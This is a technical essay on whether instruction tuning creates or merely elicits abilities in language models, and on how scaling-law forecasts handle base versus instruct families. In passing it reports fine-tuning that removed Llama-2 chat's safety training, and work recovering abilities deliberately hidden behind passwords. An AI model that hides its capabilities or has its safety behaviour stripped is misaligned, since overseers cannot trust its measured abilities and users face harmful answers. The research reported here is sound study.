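The two-step questions are a better test of ability. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of them correctly, and the copy tuned on multi-step questions answered 71%. The extra tuning contained none of the new facts, so it must have improved the model's use of them. A base model tuned on LIMA's chat examples scored 48% with the same news items in the prompt. General practice at answering questions may therefore account for about 14 points of the 37-point gain, and the other 23 came with training on multi-step questions. Adding solved two-step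 examples to the base model's prompt might also have recovered some of those 23 points, but the comparison doesn't include that condition.

### Retraining only the output layer

A different way to measure how much of tuning is superficial is to limit which part of the network may change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, restricted the change to the last layer. The earlier layers of a language model combine information from all the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The last layer is a table of weights, W, that turns h into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

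scores = W h

A higher score means a higher probability. Chen and colleagues took a base model, froze its earlier layers and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to the last one:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Chen and colleagues trained the correction ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the fully tuned model's on the same text. The correction can make an answer open with “To find the total” instead of a heading, but it cannot change how the earlier layers combine the numbers in a question. They therefore count the gain that ΔW recovers as superficial and the rest as deeper.

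Retraining the output layer of the Llama-2 base model recovered all of the chat version's improvement in safety. The 7B base model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 66% of a set of harmful requests, while the chat version and the retrained base model gave no such answers. Retraining recovered only part of the improvement in mathematics and truthfulness (measured with a benchmark called TruthfulQA). The shares in the table are calculated from the published scores.

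| Base model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, output layer retrained | GSM8K, fully tuned | Share of GSM8K gain returned | Share of TruthfulQA gain returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% | 94% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues' headline figures, 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness, cover only the two Llama-2 models. The share of the mathematics gain recovered was much lower for Mistral and Qwen, so 58% is too high as a general estimate. Qwen's share is imprecise because its gain was small.

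In one of their examples, retraining the output layer brought back the step-by-step working but not the correct total. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the retrained output layer, it worked out each cost correctly as $204, $160 and $330, but gave the sum as $894. The fully tuned model followed the same steps and reached the correct total, $694.

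This result doesn't fully support either side. The correction changed only the choice of tokens, yet it turned a very poor answer into a nearly correct one by getting the model to write out its steps. So a large part of the gain in mathematics can come from what looks like style. But about half of the gain for Llama-2, and a larger share for the other two models, required changes deeper in the network.

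A defender can reply that a deeper change is not necessarily a new ability. Solved examples in a prompt also change what the earlier layers have to combine, without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Mistral with URIAL's chat-style prompt, which raised Llama-2 13B from 6.6 to 17.7 on GSM8K. But they did not compare the tuned models with a base model given solved mathematics problems in its prompt. The share that did not return is therefore an upper limit on what tuning taught these models in mathematics, and the true amount could be much lower.

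Another of their experiments supports the view that tuning changes only how a model behaves. They trained a second kind of correction that uses only the base model's highest token scores, so it can be applied to other models with the same vocabulary. They derived it from the chat version of Llama-2 7B. It raised the GSM8K score of the 7B base model from 3.7 to 11.1 and that of the 13B base model from 6.6 to 16.8. The larger model gained more from the same correction, which suggests that the correction prompted each model to use arithmetic it already had.

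### Lambert's objection to the word “superficial”

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3's post-training, accepts much of the defenders' account but rejects their name for it. In his early 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training as “extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model”. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and often gains more that way than from the next year's chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

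Lambert argues that the LIMA paper gets “some important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons”. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. With different data, he says, the effect is “far from ‘superficial’”. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can get a base model to write out full chains of thought, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. On this view, an ability can be latent in the base model and still take a lot of work to bring out.

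Lambert also allows that tuning can teach new skills. But he writes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining. He sees the results of training on the very large mathematics tuning sets of the time, one with 14.3 million examples, as support for elicitation, because most of the gain came early in training.

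Lambert has since narrowed his position. By 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he expected the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training that specialises a model, and not for the most compute-intensive models. His reason is the growing scale of post-training. Post-training took up about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that popularised reinforcement learning on checkable problems (147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining). By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

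More computing doesn't prove that a model has learned something new, since bringing out a hidden skill could also take a lot of it. Repeated sampling can help test whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what a base model can already produce. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) consider it too coarse to treat instruction tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defends that hypothesis, arguing that critics have exploited undefined terms such as “knowledge” and “capabilities”, and proposes a measure based on program length instead.

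### Questions lost and questions gained

Researchers usually compare average scores, so they can easily miss evidence that tuning removes abilities. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions before and after tuning, half about culture and half about mathematics. If it loses as many correct answers in one subject as it gains in the other, its average score stays the same.

| Questions | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
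|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture (50) | 40 | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Mathematics (50) | 20 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| All (100) | 60 | 14 | 14 | 60 |

The model's average is 60% both before and after tuning, but its answers to 28 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The scores by subject show a loss of 10 in culture and a gain of 10 in mathematics. Only comparing the answers to each question shows all 28 changes.

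In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training, question by question on about 100 sets of questions. They argue that knowledge should be measured this way because remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

Luck complicates the count. A model that guesses among four options will sometimes guess right before tuning and wrong after it, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If p and q are the shares of questions it gets right before and after, they estimate the share lost by luck as

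(1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

and subtract this from the share of questions lost. In the invented example, p and q are both 0.6 and k is 4, so the estimate is 5.3 questions and the corrected loss is 8.7 instead of 14.

This correction looks too small. On the same assumption, the model in the example knows about 47 answers and guesses the other 53. If tuning changed nothing and the model guessed those 53 again, it would get about 10 of them right the first time and wrong the second. Subtracting 5.3 would leave an apparent loss of nearly 5%, even though the model had lost no knowledge. Harmon and colleagues compared their measure with a count limited to questions where repeated runs agreed, and the two were highly correlated. This correlation supports their ranking of subjects more than the exact size of the losses.

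One study tested instruction tuning on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 families. Forgetting was low to moderate overall, where low means below 10%, moderate means 10 to 20% and high means anything above that. It was greatest in culture and knowledge, while the gains were largest in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Base models trained on long chains of reasoning showed moderate forgetting in knowledge and high forgetting in culture, and they gained more in mathematics and logic than they did from instruction tuning. This pattern fits the view that tuning shifts a model's abilities towards whatever the tuning data contains, since a superficial change would not obviously favour mathematics over culture.

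This pattern of gains and losses also fits a more modest explanation, which Harmon and colleagues raise. When a model loses a question, it may still have the answer, but the test no longer brings it out. A gained question often reflects better elicitation. They saw this when they read the responses. When asked who was the president of the US, a model with extra training on code might give a response followed by program code, with the answer buried inside it. Another model, trained to reason about code, gave the number instead of the option's letter when the options were numbers. When the researchers tested models with extra pretraining on code or mathematics without solved examples in the prompt, forgetting appeared to be large, and adding the examples removed much of it. The main comparison also tested the two kinds of model differently, giving solved examples to base models but not to tuned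 ones.

### Mixing the weights of base and instruct models

If tuning both helps and harms a model, applying only part of it might keep more of the help than the harm. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tried this without any further training. A base model and its instruct version have the same structure, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and it is possible to take a point between them:

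W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_instruct − W_base)

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the instruct model at λ = 1. At λ = 1/2, every weight is halfway between theirs. İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of λ for each of 18 open-weight models. They tested the mixtures on 21 tasks, such as classifying text and finding answers in a passage, always with solved examples in the prompt. They also compared each mixture's open-ended answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the instruct model to the mixture that did best on the 21 tasks.

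| Model | Few-shot score, base | Few-shot score, instruct | Few-shot score, best mixture | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |
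| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | – |

Full tuning was never the best setting for few-shot tasks. For 17 of the 18 models, some mixture of the base and instruct versions beat the better of the two, by up to 2.5 points. Half of the base models also beat their instruct versions. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ from the same scores they report, which inflates the gains a little, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

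The loss in instruction following varied widely. For many of the larger models, the win rate barely fell until λ was well below 1. At λ = 5/8, Llama-3 70B had a few-shot score 4.9% higher than the instruct version's, while its win rate fell by no more than 1% in relative terms. Some of the few-shot loss from tuning is therefore not necessary for making a good assistant.

İrsoy and colleagues scored many of the tasks by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers, so a chatty reply could not lower those scores. This weakens the objection a defender would raise, that few-shot prompts suit the base model while chat training makes a model more inclined to hold a conversation. İrsoy and colleagues suspect something similar, since a chatty reply is harder for a scoring program to read.

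### Suppressed or erased

Recovering a lost ability by interpolating toward the base model does not by itself show that tuning had only suppressed it, because interpolation puts back some of the base model's weights. Suppose a single weight stores a fact, and the model recalls the fact whenever the weight is at least 0.4. The weight is 1 in the base model and 0 after tuning, so the instruct model has no trace of the fact. Halfway between the two models, at λ = 1/2, the weight is 0.5 and the model recalls the fact again.

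Chen and colleagues' work on safety has the same limitation. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on data that undid its safety training, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 96%. When they added a correction extracted from the original chat model, the rate fell to 8%. Because the correction came from the original model, this recovery doesn't show that any of the safe behaviour had survived in the damaged one.

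A mixture can outperform both of the models it combines. Tuning may teach the model something useful for these tasks but also a habit that gets in the way, and the mixture may keep most of the benefit with less of the habit. Alternatively, averaging weights may improve models in general, however they differ. İrsoy and colleagues note that Meta averaged saved versions of Llama 3.3 during its training, and that mixing helped that model much less than it helped Llama 2.

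Averaging doesn't always help. Harmon and colleagues mixed Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and OpenThinker3 7B, a reasoning model, each with the model it was trained from, and even a small share of the earlier weights lowered the scores. They suspect that training had moved the two sets of weights too far apart. Both models had heavy specialised training, so the result doesn't contradict İrsoy and colleagues' findings on ordinary instruct models. But it does mean that if mixing fails to recover an ability, that isn't evidence that the ability is gone.

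A fairer test is to try to recover the ability from the instruct model, either with better prompts alone or with light training that doesn't supply the missing answers. Greenblatt and Roger recovered abilities they had hidden behind passwords this way. Suppression can also be hard to undo. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx left the instruct version of Llama-3 8B out of their experiment with news items because its developers had trained it so strongly to refuse questions about events after its cutoff. When the researchers tried to train the refusals away, for example with a higher learning rate, the model's behaviour got worse.

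## The case for treating base and instruct models as separate families

Researchers who forecast benchmark scores have to decide whether one curve can describe both a base model and its instruct version before anyone has worked out whether tuning suppresses abilities or erases them. Some leave tuned models out of the analysis. Others include them but treat each instruct version as its own family, so that its scores can differ from the base model's for any reason.

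### Why forecasters sort models into families

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources its developer spent on training it. The usual measure of those resources is C, the number of arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with s weights and t training tokens needs

C ≈ 6st

Within one family, a model's error on a test tends to follow a straight line on logarithmic scales:

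log(error) ≈ a + b log C

The constants a and b differ between families because developers use different data and methods, so the same amount of computing produces different results. But most families have only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit a reliable line. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore pooled 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a pattern that all the families share.

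They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight benchmarks, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three accounted for about 97%. They describe these three as general, reasoning and programming capability. In each family whose training they could compare, the first component rose almost linearly with log C, but the slopes varied widely. A tenfold increase in computing raised the component by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta.

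In this account, a model's family affects only how much capability a given amount of computing produces, so two models with the same components should do about equally well on a new task, regardless of who made them or how much computing they took.

Ruan and colleagues left tuned models out of their main analysis "to avoid the complexities introduced by instruction tuning". They analysed tuned models separately, including closed ones such as GPT-4, and report similar results. They also used weaker tuned models to accurately predict GPT-4's score on AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take many rounds of action. Tuned models therefore follow regular patterns among themselves, but analysing them separately doesn't show whether a base model and its own instruct version follow the same pattern.

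### How Sloth calculates a score

Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to predict a large model's scores before anyone trains it, using a small model from the same family. One small model gives only one data point, which is not enough to determine a slope, so their method, Sloth, assumes that all families have the same slopes and differ only in their starting level.

The calculation has three steps. The first gives the model a level for each of a few latent skills, in the statistical sense of "latent". For skill k and family i,

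skillₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ (log s)(log t)

The constant αᵢₖ is the family intercept, which each family has for each skill, while the three β's are the same for every family. The last term lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it was trained on. Maia Polo and colleagues included it because size seemed to help some families far more than others. On MMLU-Pro and BBH, size hardly improved scores in the Pythia family, which had little training data, but made a large difference in Qwen 2, which had much more.

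The next step combines the skills into an index for each benchmark j:

indexⱼ = λⱼ₁ skill₁ + λⱼ₂ skill₂ + … + bⱼ

The λ's are called loadings. A large loading means the benchmark depends heavily on that skill. The constant bⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is in general.

Finally, a link function turns the index, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1:

scoreⱼ = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + e^(−indexⱼ))

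Here γⱼ is the score a model would get by guessing, such as 0.25 on questions with four options. This S-shaped link is the logistic function. Sloth also has a more flexible version that learns the link's shape from the data, but the researchers use the logistic version to interpret the skills.

None of these equations has a term for tuning. A base model and its instruct version have the same number of weights, and tuning adds so few tokens that t hardly changes. If the two shared a family, Sloth would predict nearly the same score for both on every benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues avoid this by giving them separate intercepts, which they expect to absorb anything the other terms leave out, including data quality and post-training. This increases the number of families in their data from 30 to 53.

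Treating base and instruct models as separate families adds few parameters to this kind of model. With three skills and twelve benchmarks, each extra family adds three parameters, so going from 30 families to 53 raises the total from 159 to 228. An otherwise similar method that gives each family a separate intercept for every benchmark would need 672.

### An example with two skills

Suppose a model has only two skills, reasoning and instruction following, that guessing earns no points, and that each bⱼ is zero. Tuning leaves reasoning at 0.5 and raises instruction following from −1 to 1. A test resembling IFEval has a loading of 0.2 on reasoning and 1.5 on instruction following, while a mathematics test has loadings of 1.2 and 0.3.

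| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction following | −1 | 1 |
| Index on the IFEval-like test | 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × (−1) = −1.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.6 |
| Score on the IFEval-like test | 20% | 83% |
| Index on the mathematics test | 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.3 | 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Score on the mathematics test | 57% | 71% |

The mathematics score rises by 14 points although reasoning hasn't changed. The whole gain comes from better instruction following, on which the score has a small loading, perhaps because the test only accepts answers in a certain form. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores could easily conclude that tuning had made the model better at mathematics.

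In this example, if both versions shared an intercept, the best a forecaster could do would be to place instruction following somewhere in between, say at 0. The predicted score on the IFEval-like test would then be 52% for both versions, more than 30 points too high for the base model and more than 30 too low for the instruct model. On the mathematics test, the prediction would be about 65% and the errors about 7 points. The case for separate families is therefore strong for a benchmark like IFEval and much weaker for one that depends mostly on reasoning.

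Sloth's equation for skills comes from economics, where similar equations describe how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into output. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore interpret the intercept as a family's efficiency at turning computing into skill. This interpretation is natural for differences in pretraining but fits tuning less well. If each doubling of size added 0.25 to instruction following in the example, tuning would have the same effect as eight doublings, or making the model 256 times as large. But it would be odd to describe a base model that ignores requests as a very inefficient use of computing.

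### Sloth's results on tuning

The scores come from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face tested open models. To interpret the skills, Maia Polo and colleagues used the models with scores on both versions, which cover 15 of the 30 original families. They chose three skills because that number gave the best predictions, then named each skill after the benchmarks with high loadings on it.

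| Skill | Main benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about stories) |
| Knowledge | ARC (school science), HellaSwag, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) |
| Instruction following | IFEval |

They then plotted the skill of each instruct model against that of its base model. Instruction following rose strongly in every family shown, and by much more than changes in size or training data could explain. The effects on knowledge were mixed, with no strong evidence of a change in either direction.

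The paper gives two accounts of how tuning affects reasoning. The caption to the plot describes a "moderate and negative effect", but the main text finds no clear rule and concludes that tuning can improve or worsen a model's reasoning. The captions to two further plots, which use two and four skills instead of three, also describe a negative effect on mathematical reasoning. Both accounts could be right if reasoning fell in most families and rose in a few. But the plots have no error bars, so it's hard to tell a small fall from noise, and the main text's conclusion is safer.

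The gain in instruction following is much clearer, but the researchers define this skill using only one benchmark, IFEval. Saying that tuning raises instruction following therefore means little more than that tuned models score higher on IFEval.

### 285 models in 170 families

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all five of Sloth's authors, extended the approach in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They kept the same equation for skills and rule for splitting families, and expanded the data to 285 models in 170 families. They also treated each score as a random draw around its predicted value, and each family's intercepts as random draws from a bell curve. This let them state how uncertain their estimates are, which Sloth does not do.

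Cai and colleagues treat Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as different families because it is "hard to predict what effect fine-tuning can have" on the behaviour of different models. This is a practical reason, but they also describe a family as a set of models that typically share pretraining procedures, data sources and architecture, and by that description a base model and its instruct version belong together. They call their families a "working grouping", which is fair, since they group models for the calculation and don't claim that the groups reflect natural divisions.

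Their rule sorts 285 models into 170 families, so at least 55 families must consist of a single model. Many of these models are versions that developers made from someone else's model. For example, several models called "calme", all tuned from Qwen 2, each have their own family.

Cai and colleagues compare families by calculating a range of plausible values for each family's intercepts. They compared Yi-1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, with its chat version on four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical or linguistic reasoning. The chat version was clearly better at instruction following, and the differences in the other three skills were minimal. Cai and colleagues suggest that following instructions may even help a little with mathematics. They contrast this with Sloth, which they say found instruct models to be worse at reasoning. Their summary matches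 Sloth's captions but not its text.

This single comparison covers only two families with three sizes each, so it can't show what tuning does in general. But it shows most clearly which part of the split matters. For Yi-1.5, a forecaster could have used the same intercepts for the base and instruct versions in three of the four skills and lost very little accuracy.

### Family intercepts and prediction errors

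The strongest argument for family intercepts is that they improve forecasts. Cai and colleagues withheld about ten models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and its instruct version, and predicted their scores with several methods. The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, for a formula based only on the amount of computing and for one that adds an intercept for each family.

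| Benchmark | Computing only | Computing and family intercept |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 23.7 | 6.2 |
| IFEval | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| MMLU | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| MATH | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| All twelve benchmarks | 14.2 | 4.8 |

Family intercepts cut the average error by two thirds. This simple formula also had a lower average error than Cai and colleagues' own four-skill model (7.1 points) and the best version of Sloth (5.9 points). They prefer their model because it is easier to interpret. The result is good evidence for intercepts of some kind, but not evidence that the latent skills are real.

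It also doesn't show whether base and instruct versions need separate intercepts. It compares using family intercepts with using none, and those intercepts capture the difference between Llama 3 and OLMo as well as the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct. The improvement could come mostly from differences in pretraining. To isolate the effect of the split, someone would have to compare the 170 families with a smaller number in which tuned versions share their base model's intercept, or test one of the other ways of grouping models.

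Sloth's tests have a similar gap. Maia Polo and colleagues withheld all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the others' scores. When they tested an instruct family, they removed the matching base family from the data, and vice versa. This was sensible, because the two are so closely related that one's scores might reveal the other's. But it means the tests never measured how well a base model's intercept would have worked for its instruct version.

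On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with one intercept shared by all families predicted about as well as versions with a separate intercept for each family. For AgentBench, the researchers had to use a shared intercept because, with separate ones, the model would have overfitted the small amount of data.

### The same shift at every size

Giving the two versions separate intercepts may seem to leave the effect of tuning completely open, but it doesn't. Since both have the same slopes and the same size and training data, subtracting one skill equation from the other leaves only the intercepts:

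skillₖ(instruct) − skillₖ(base) = αₖ(instruct) − αₖ(base)

Neither s nor t appears on the right side of the equation, so using it means assuming that tuning changes a skill by the same amount in a model with 1 billion weights as in one with 70 billion.

The change in scores can still vary with model size, because the link function is S-shaped. If tuning adds 1 to the index, a score of 12% rises to 27%, a score of 50% rises to 73%, and a score of 88% rises only to 95%. So if tuning raises a large model's score less than a small one's, that alone doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

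But if the change in skill does depend on model size, the forecasts become less accurate. On the mathematics test, for example, tuning might lower reasoning by 0.6 in a small model and not at all in a large one. A forecaster who has only the small instruct model would apply its loss of 0.6 to the large one. If the large instruct model actually scores 71%, with an index of 0.9, the predicted index would be 0.9 − 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the predicted score 54%. If the data included both instruct models, the fitted loss would fall between 0 and 0.6 and be wrong for both.

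There is some reason to expect this. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget less during instruction tuning, which suggests that the harm from tuning depends on size. The slopes that Ruan and colleagues measured also differed fourfold between Llama 2 and OPT, but this is weaker evidence against Sloth than it looks, because OPT's scores were often close to chance, where any S-shaped curve is flat, and Sloth's combined term for size and data can account for some of the remaining difference. That term can't explain the effects of tuning, because the base and instruct versions have the same values of s and t.

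Other results suggest that the assumption is good enough for some forecasts. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Sloth without either version of Llama 3 70B, then predicted both versions' scores on a programming test. They describe the accuracy as decent, although they could estimate the effect of tuning only from smaller models. Cai and colleagues calculated ranges that should contain 95% of scores. Nearly all the observed scores of the models they withheld, including those of large instruct models, fell within these ranges. The ranges were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and MuSR.

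These tests check predicted scores, in which errors in separate skills can cancel out. They also cover few pairs of base and instruct models. Cai and colleagues propose that future work let the slopes differ between families, since base and post-trained models, for example, may gain differently from more weights or data. Their data make this difficult because a slope can't be estimated from one model, and at least 55 of their 170 families have only one.

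### Different skills from the same scores

Forecasters can check a predicted score against a real one but can't check a latent skill this way, and many different sets of skills produce exactly the same scores.

The two-skill example shows how much this matters. The table gives three descriptions of the same model before and after tuning. Instruction following rises from −1 to 1 in all three. The descriptions differ only in how they define reasoning, with the loadings adjusted to match.

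| | Description A | Description B | Description C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test: loadings on reasoning and instruction following | 1.2 and 0.3 | 1.2 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.42 |
| IFEval-like test: loadings on reasoning and instruction following | 0.2 and 1.5 | 0.2 and 1.45 | 0.2 and 1.52 |
| Reasoning before tuning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning after tuning | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics score | 57% → 71% | 57% → 71% | 57% → 71% |
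| IFEval-like score | 20% → 83% | 20% → 83% | 20% → 83% |

Tuning leaves reasoning unchanged in description A, raises it in B and lowers it in C, yet all three fit the scores perfectly. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all three predict the same score in every case. Maia Polo and colleagues prove more generally that, in the version of Sloth they interpret, the scores determine the loadings and skills only up to a transformation of this kind, which statisticians call a rotation.

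Analysts need a rule from outside the data to choose among the possibilities. Maia Polo and colleagues used a standard method that looks for a solution in which each benchmark depends on few skills. Cai and colleagues picked four benchmarks as anchors, including MATH and IFEval, and required each to depend on just one skill. Both rules make the skills easier to name, but neither is evidence that a model's abilities are divided that way.

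The anchors limit what Cai and colleagues can find out about tuning. Because their model lets MATH scores depend only on mathematical skill, it treats any effect of tuning on those scores as a change in that skill, as in description B. If an instruct model did better on MATH only because it put its answers in the right form, their model would still give it a higher estimate of mathematical skill. They got similar loadings with two other sets of anchors, but both sets also included MATH. More reassuringly, two standard rotation methods that didn't restrict MATH to one skill gave it only small loadings on the others.

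The result also depends on the number of skills. Sloth reports that with two skills, instruction following merges with other abilities and the large gain from tuning is no longer visible. With four, the gain reappears, but the researchers say their interpretation of instruction following no longer holds. Cai and colleagues used a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Six skills scored best, but three of them were so closely correlated that the team settled on four, which fitted almost as well.

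The two papers also give opposite advice on the best combination of model size and training data for a fixed amount of computing. The table shows the combination each recommends for 10²¹ operations.

| Skill | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including mathematics (Maia Polo and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics (Cai and colleagues) | 0.07 | 2.39 |
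| Knowledge, including HellaSwag (Maia Polo and colleagues) | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| Common sense, anchored on HellaSwag (Cai and colleagues) | 1.12 | 0.15 |

Sloth recommends a larger model trained on less data for reasoning, and a smaller model trained on more data for knowledge. The later paper recommends a small model with a lot of data for mathematics, and a larger model with little data for common sense. The exact figures mean little, because all four are at the edge of the range that the researchers allowed. But the direction reverses for both kinds of skill, even though the teams overlap and used the same leaderboards. If the choice of method can reverse a finding about size and data, which vary enormously between models, then a finding that reasoning falls moderately after tuning is not reliable.

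### What a separate intercept can show

If a statistical model has separate intercepts for base and instruct models, the two estimates will nearly always differ, because random variation in the scores is enough to separate them. The analyst therefore assumes the split before looking at the results, and only the size of the difference, reported with its uncertainty, can count as a finding. The Yi-1.5 comparison provides this, and the difference was clear in one of four skills.

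The uncertainty may also be larger than calculated. Cai and colleagues' method assumes that different families' intercepts are independent, and its guarantees depend on having many families. But Llama 3, Llama 3 Instruct and the many versions that other developers tuned from them all get most of their weights from the same pretraining, so counting them as separate families overstates how varied the data is.

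Even a large and certain difference in scores is measured under particular test conditions. The intercept absorbs everything that distinguishes one family from another, which can include how well the leaderboard's prompts suit each kind of model. The result for Yi-1.5 also fits both other views of tuning. People who think tuning is superficial would expect a large gain on a test of following instructions and little change elsewhere. Those who think it changes abilities can reply that following precise instructions is an ability, and that an average over a whole skill can hide gains and losses on individual questions.

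Suppose again that a base model needs solved examples in its prompt to match its instruct version. Sloth would give the instruct version a higher intercept if a leaderboard tested both models without examples. If the leaderboard included solved examples in the base model's prompt, the two intercepts could be equal, even though neither model's weights had changed.

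## Whether score differences reflect ability or the form of the test

Maia Polo, Cai and their colleagues took their scores from both versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order, which makes the scores easy to reproduce. But a base model and its instruct version can respond very differently to the same prompt, so identical conditions may still favour one of them.

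### What the two leaderboards did

The table shows the conditions for four benchmarks on the first leaderboard and all six on the second. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes the first leaderboard's settings, which its experiments copied. Hugging Face documents the second leaderboard's settings.

| Version | Benchmark | Solved examples | What the score depends on |
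|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MMLU | 5 | Probabilities, with the options listed in the prompt |
| 1 | ARC | 25 | Probabilities, with no options listed |
| 1 | HellaSwag | 10 | Probabilities, with no options listed |
| 1 | GSM8K | 5 | Written answer |
| 2 | MMLU-Pro | 5 | Probabilities |
| 2 | BBH | 3 | Probabilities |
| 2 | GPQA | 0 | Probabilities |
| 2 | MuSR | 0 | Probabilities |
| 2 | MATH (hardest problems) | 4 | Written answer in a fixed form |
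| 2 | IFEval | 0 | Written response, checked by a program |

Hugging Face announced the second version of its leaderboard in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The new version added support for chat templates and rescaled the scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. Hugging Face acknowledges in the announcement that IFEval's format tends to favour instruct models.

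In one early result that went the other way, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, far below its base version's 19.67. On GPQA's four-option questions, these scores correspond to about 29% and 40% correct. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. The score depends on probabilities, so the instruct model can't have lost points by writing a long-winded reply. But it also couldn't reason before answering, as many people would let it do on a hard science question. A result under one set of conditions can't show whether the model lost knowledge or scored lower because of how it was tested.

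### Solved examples and chat templates

Tests without solved examples usually favour the instruct version because, as the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes, base models can't handle a question on its own. The research centre Stanford CRFM left examples out of its Arabic tests because all the models were instruction-tuned. That was reasonable for those models, but it can make a base model score far below its ability, as happened to Llama-2 13B in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tests on GSM8K.

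A chat template should also favour the instruct version, since its developers trained it on the template's markers. Liu and colleagues' base model scored zero with one conversational template. But templates don't reliably help tuned models either. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that adding the template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models, usually by a lot, although the prompt included one solved example in both conditions.

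Leaving out the chat template gives both versions the same input, but it can still bias the comparison. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving it out as the fairer way to compare chat models with base models, because doing so made a method for identifying related models 1 to 3% more accurate. That method works better when two versions of a model look alike, but a study of what tuning changed may need the template to reveal the differences.

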